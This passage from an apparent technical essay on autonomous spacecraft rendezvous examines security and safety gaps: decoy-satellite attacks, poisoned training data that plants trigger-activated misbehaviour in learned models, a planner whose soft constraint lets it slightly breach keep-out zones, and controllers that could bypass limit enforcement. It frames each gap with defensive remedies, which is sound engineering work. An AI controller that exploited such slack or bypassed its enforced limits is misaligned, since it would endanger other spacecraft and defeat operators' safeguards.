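An intruder could make the same change deliberately. CYSEC's *HoneySat* describes a decoy satellite system that researchers put on the public internet. It drew four hostile sessions, in which visitors sent 22 commands meant for the flight software. That is far too little data to estimate how often people attack real satellites, but it shows that some people will send commands to a satellite they don't own if they find a way in.

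A digital signature lets the spacecraft check who sent a new limit and whether anyone altered it on the way. It does not show that the number is right, so an authorised operator's typing error would carry a valid signature. A second check can reject any radius below a fixed minimum, and a mission can require two people to approve a change.

A servicer that behaves perfectly during its approach could still pass on or receive harmful code once it docks. The Aerospace Corporation warns that docked vehicles may share data connections through which one can load software or tables of settings into the other. Both vehicles can reduce the risk by keeping the connection closed unless the job needs it.

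Learned software gives attackers another opportunity because operators may retrain it during a mission. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) reports that engineers at ESA's operations centre helped identify poisoned training data as one of the main real threats to AI there. An attacker can use such data to make a model misbehave when a particular pattern appears in its input and work normally otherwise. The concern was about software that forecasts a satellite's health and plans its activities, but a learned flight controller that operators retrained during a mission would have the same weakness.

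#### When the controller relaxes its own limits

Nobody has to break in if the design allows the controller to loosen a limit. The planner in *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* includes such an allowance in its keep-out rule:

g + s ≥ 0, with s ≥ 0

Here g is positive outside the zone and negative inside it, and s is the amount by which the planner may break the rule. Each violation adds a penalty of λs² to the plan, where λ is a number the engineers choose. The allowance keeps the planner from getting stuck when limits conflict, but squaring s penalises small violations only lightly. If g is measured in metres, the penalty for entering the zone by 10 cm is only a hundredth of the penalty for entering it by 1 m, so the planner tends to cut the edge slightly whenever the zone is in its way.

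Engineers can allow for this by drawing the flexible boundary some distance outside a fixed one that a separate program enforces. The fixed boundary helps only if the planner cannot bypass that program. The surest way to prevent a bypass is to connect the thruster valves only to the processor that runs the filter. Astrobee's separate processors give similar protection, except when guest code replaces the controller.

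Locking the limits can also stop engineers from solving problems after launch. When ETS-VII's thrusters misfired in 1998, engineers rewrote the onboard software and the satellite docked. If the software had been permanently locked before launch, they might have had to give up. As a compromise, a mission can lock only a few outer limits, such as the smallest permitted zone and the largest permitted burn, and leave the rest open to authorised changes.

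### A target that moves

Passive safety assumes that the target stays on its orbit. If a servicer's engines failed while it was at rest 175 m behind a target at an altitude of 600 km, it would stay there as long as the target did nothing. But if the target made a forward burn of 1 cm/s, it would drift back to the servicer's position one orbit later.

The servicer can do nothing about this without engines, so the target's operator has to agree either to make no burns during the approach or to screen each one against the servicer's path. This works for a customer's satellite, but the operator of an uncooperative satellite may refuse.

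*Convex Pursuit–Evasion Games for Spacecraft Proximity Operations on Circular and Elliptical Orbits* (Iskender, 2026) simulates an inspecting craft that can accelerate twice as hard as its target and must come within 50 m of it. In 200 trials with varied starting conditions, the inspecting craft succeeded 99% of the time against a passive target and 25% of the time against one that manoeuvred to get away. Against the evading target, it succeeded in 44% of trials that started less than 320 m away but only 5% of those that started beyond 400 m.

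Iskender also derives a test for whether the chase is hopeless. For any direction, let P be the farthest the inspector can travel that way by the end of the encounter, and E the farthest the target can. The target can always finish at least this far away:

guaranteed separation = largest value of E − P over all directions

If the guaranteed separation is more than 50 m, the inspector cannot succeed, whatever thrust it uses. In one 300-second example, the separation was about 72 m and the target escaped. When the encounter lasted 450 seconds, the inspector's stronger thrusters had time to make up the difference. The test correctly separated escapes from captures in all 200 trials, although none of them fell very close to the dividing line.

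Poor navigation makes pursuit even harder. In a separate set of 100 trials, the inspector succeeded 27% of the time when it had the target's exact position, and 11% of the time when it used a camera that measured direction well but distance poorly.

If the target escapes, the mission has only failed, but a servicer that keeps chasing can cause an accident. In ten other simulated pursuits, none longer than ten minutes, the inspector used between 1.4 and 3.3 m/s of velocity change, compared with about 0.8 m/s for the whole sequence of passively safe inspection ellipses simulated by the German Aerospace Center. A chase also leaves the servicer moving fast on paths that nobody has screened. The safest rule for a commercial servicer is therefore to retreat if the target makes an unexpected burn, even when Iskender's test indicates that the servicer could catch up.

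Testing also has to change, because random trials rarely include the worst thing an opponent could do. Thus 30,000 collision-free runs against a passive target are not evidence that the collision risk is 1 in 10,000 when the other satellite is trying to cause a collision. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026) describes one program that learned to land a simulated craft on the Moon while another searched for plausible disturbances that would make it fail. In early results, the search exposed weaknesses that random disturbances had missed. Thorup and colleagues propose adding a similar opponent to the training of their docking network.

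### Wrong limits and unnecessary aborts

A limit can be secure and correctly programmed but still set at the wrong value. Under the sizing rule for ClearSpace-1's earlier target, the keep-out radius would be 7.5 m for a servicer reaching 4 m from its centre and a target reaching 1 m. If a broken antenna stuck out 4 m from the target's centre, the servicer's arms could touch it when the centres were 8 m apart, before the servicer reached the zone. The remedy is to inspect the target from farther away and recalculate the zone before approaching.

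Making every limit stricter to allow for such uncertainty would cause more aborts. If a mission could spare 30% of its total velocity change and each retreat and new approach used about 10%, as planned for ClearSpace-1, three false alarms would use up the spare propellant, and a fourth could end the mission. An attacker could therefore stop a servicer without controlling it, by repeatedly triggering its aborts. Similarly, Vanlyssel and colleagues note that a false sensor reading could force a satellite into safe mode.

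One recommendation is to compare several sensors before taking disruptive action. This reduces false alarms but can also delay or prevent a necessary abort. The table shows the trade-off for three independent sensors. Each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on a safe approach and a 1% chance of missing a real danger.

| Rule for aborting | False abort on a safe approach | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
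| Any one sensor raises an alarm | About 3% | 1 in a million |
| At least two agree | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |
| All three agree | 1 in a million | About 3% |

The best rule depends on the distance. At 1 km, a servicer on a passively safe path has time to wait for a second sensor to confirm an alarm, but at 5 m one credible alarm should be enough. The figures hold only if the sensors fail independently, and an attacker who understands the system would try to deceive two of them at once.

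Repeated aborts also need their own rule. The servicer can respond to them by moving to a distant coasting path and waiting for operators to find the cause. This delays the mission but leaves the servicer with propellant for another attempt. Disabling the abort after three alarms would be dangerous, since the fourth might be real.

In *Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?*, Thummala, Rice and Falco argue that designers should treat keeping the mission running as a basic security requirement. This is a useful reminder that shutting down is not always safe, because a spacecraft that switches itself off may run short of power or lose contact for good. The argument is weaker when a servicer is within a few metres of somebody else's satellite, because that satellite's mission is also at stake.

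### What the remedies cost

No single remedy covers all these gaps, and each one brings a new way to lose a mission.

| Remedy | What it can stop | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor | False data from one source | A fault or deception that affects both sensors | Weight, power and more false alarms |
| Authenticated commands | Forged commands and limits | Mistakes by authorised operators; stolen keys | Operators may lock themselves out |
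| Limits in separate hardware | A controller that alters or bypasses its limits | Wrong limits and false sensor data | Errors are harder to correct in orbit |
| Caps on thrust and propellant | Long mistaken burns and waste | Slow movement towards the target | Weaker escape burns or an unfinished mission |
| Stop command from the ground | Harm that develops slowly enough for people to notice | Anything between radio passes or in the last seconds | Approaches must wait for contact |

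An independent sensor deserves priority because most of the other remedies depend on accurate data. Separate hardware that relied on the same navigation estimate as the guidance software would not have saved DART. A barrier filter's proof also depends on accurate data.

Authentication works well against intruders, but it can also block the rightful operator. Many systems number their commands so that the spacecraft will reject an old one that someone has recorded and sent again. If a computer restart erases the spacecraft's count, it may reject genuine commands until its count matches the operator's again. A recovery method that skips authentication would solve this but give intruders a way in. Protection between components on board is less mature. In a paper for The Aerospace Corporation, Bailey (2025) lists eight areas that need more research, including designs in which no component automatically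 trusts another.

Caps on velocity change create a similar conflict because they also limit how fast a servicer can retreat. A servicer closing at 5 cm/s needs 15 cm/s of velocity change to leave at 10 cm/s. With a 10 cm/s cap, the servicer can retreat at only 5 cm/s. Engineers could exempt burns that point away from the target, but the exemption depends on knowing which way the servicer is facing. If the attitude estimate is wrong by 180°, the exempt burn will push the servicer towards the target. The hardware therefore needs an independent attitude check before it permits the larger burn.

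A stop command works only if it reaches the spacecraft in time. If a servicer has one radio pass per orbit and operators just miss it, a servicer closing at 5 cm/s will travel about 290 m before the next pass. More ground stations or a relay satellite can shorten the gap, but they cost money. Planners can also schedule the final approach for a period of contact, but a delay of a few minutes may then postpone the capture until the next pass with suitable sunlight.

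The stop command also has to do different things at different distances. On a passively safe path 1 km from the target, "stop" can mean shutting off the thrusters. At 5 m and closing at 5 cm/s, shutting them off would lead to a collision in under two minutes, so the same command has to start a retreat. That retreat depends on working thrusters and a correct estimate of where the target is.
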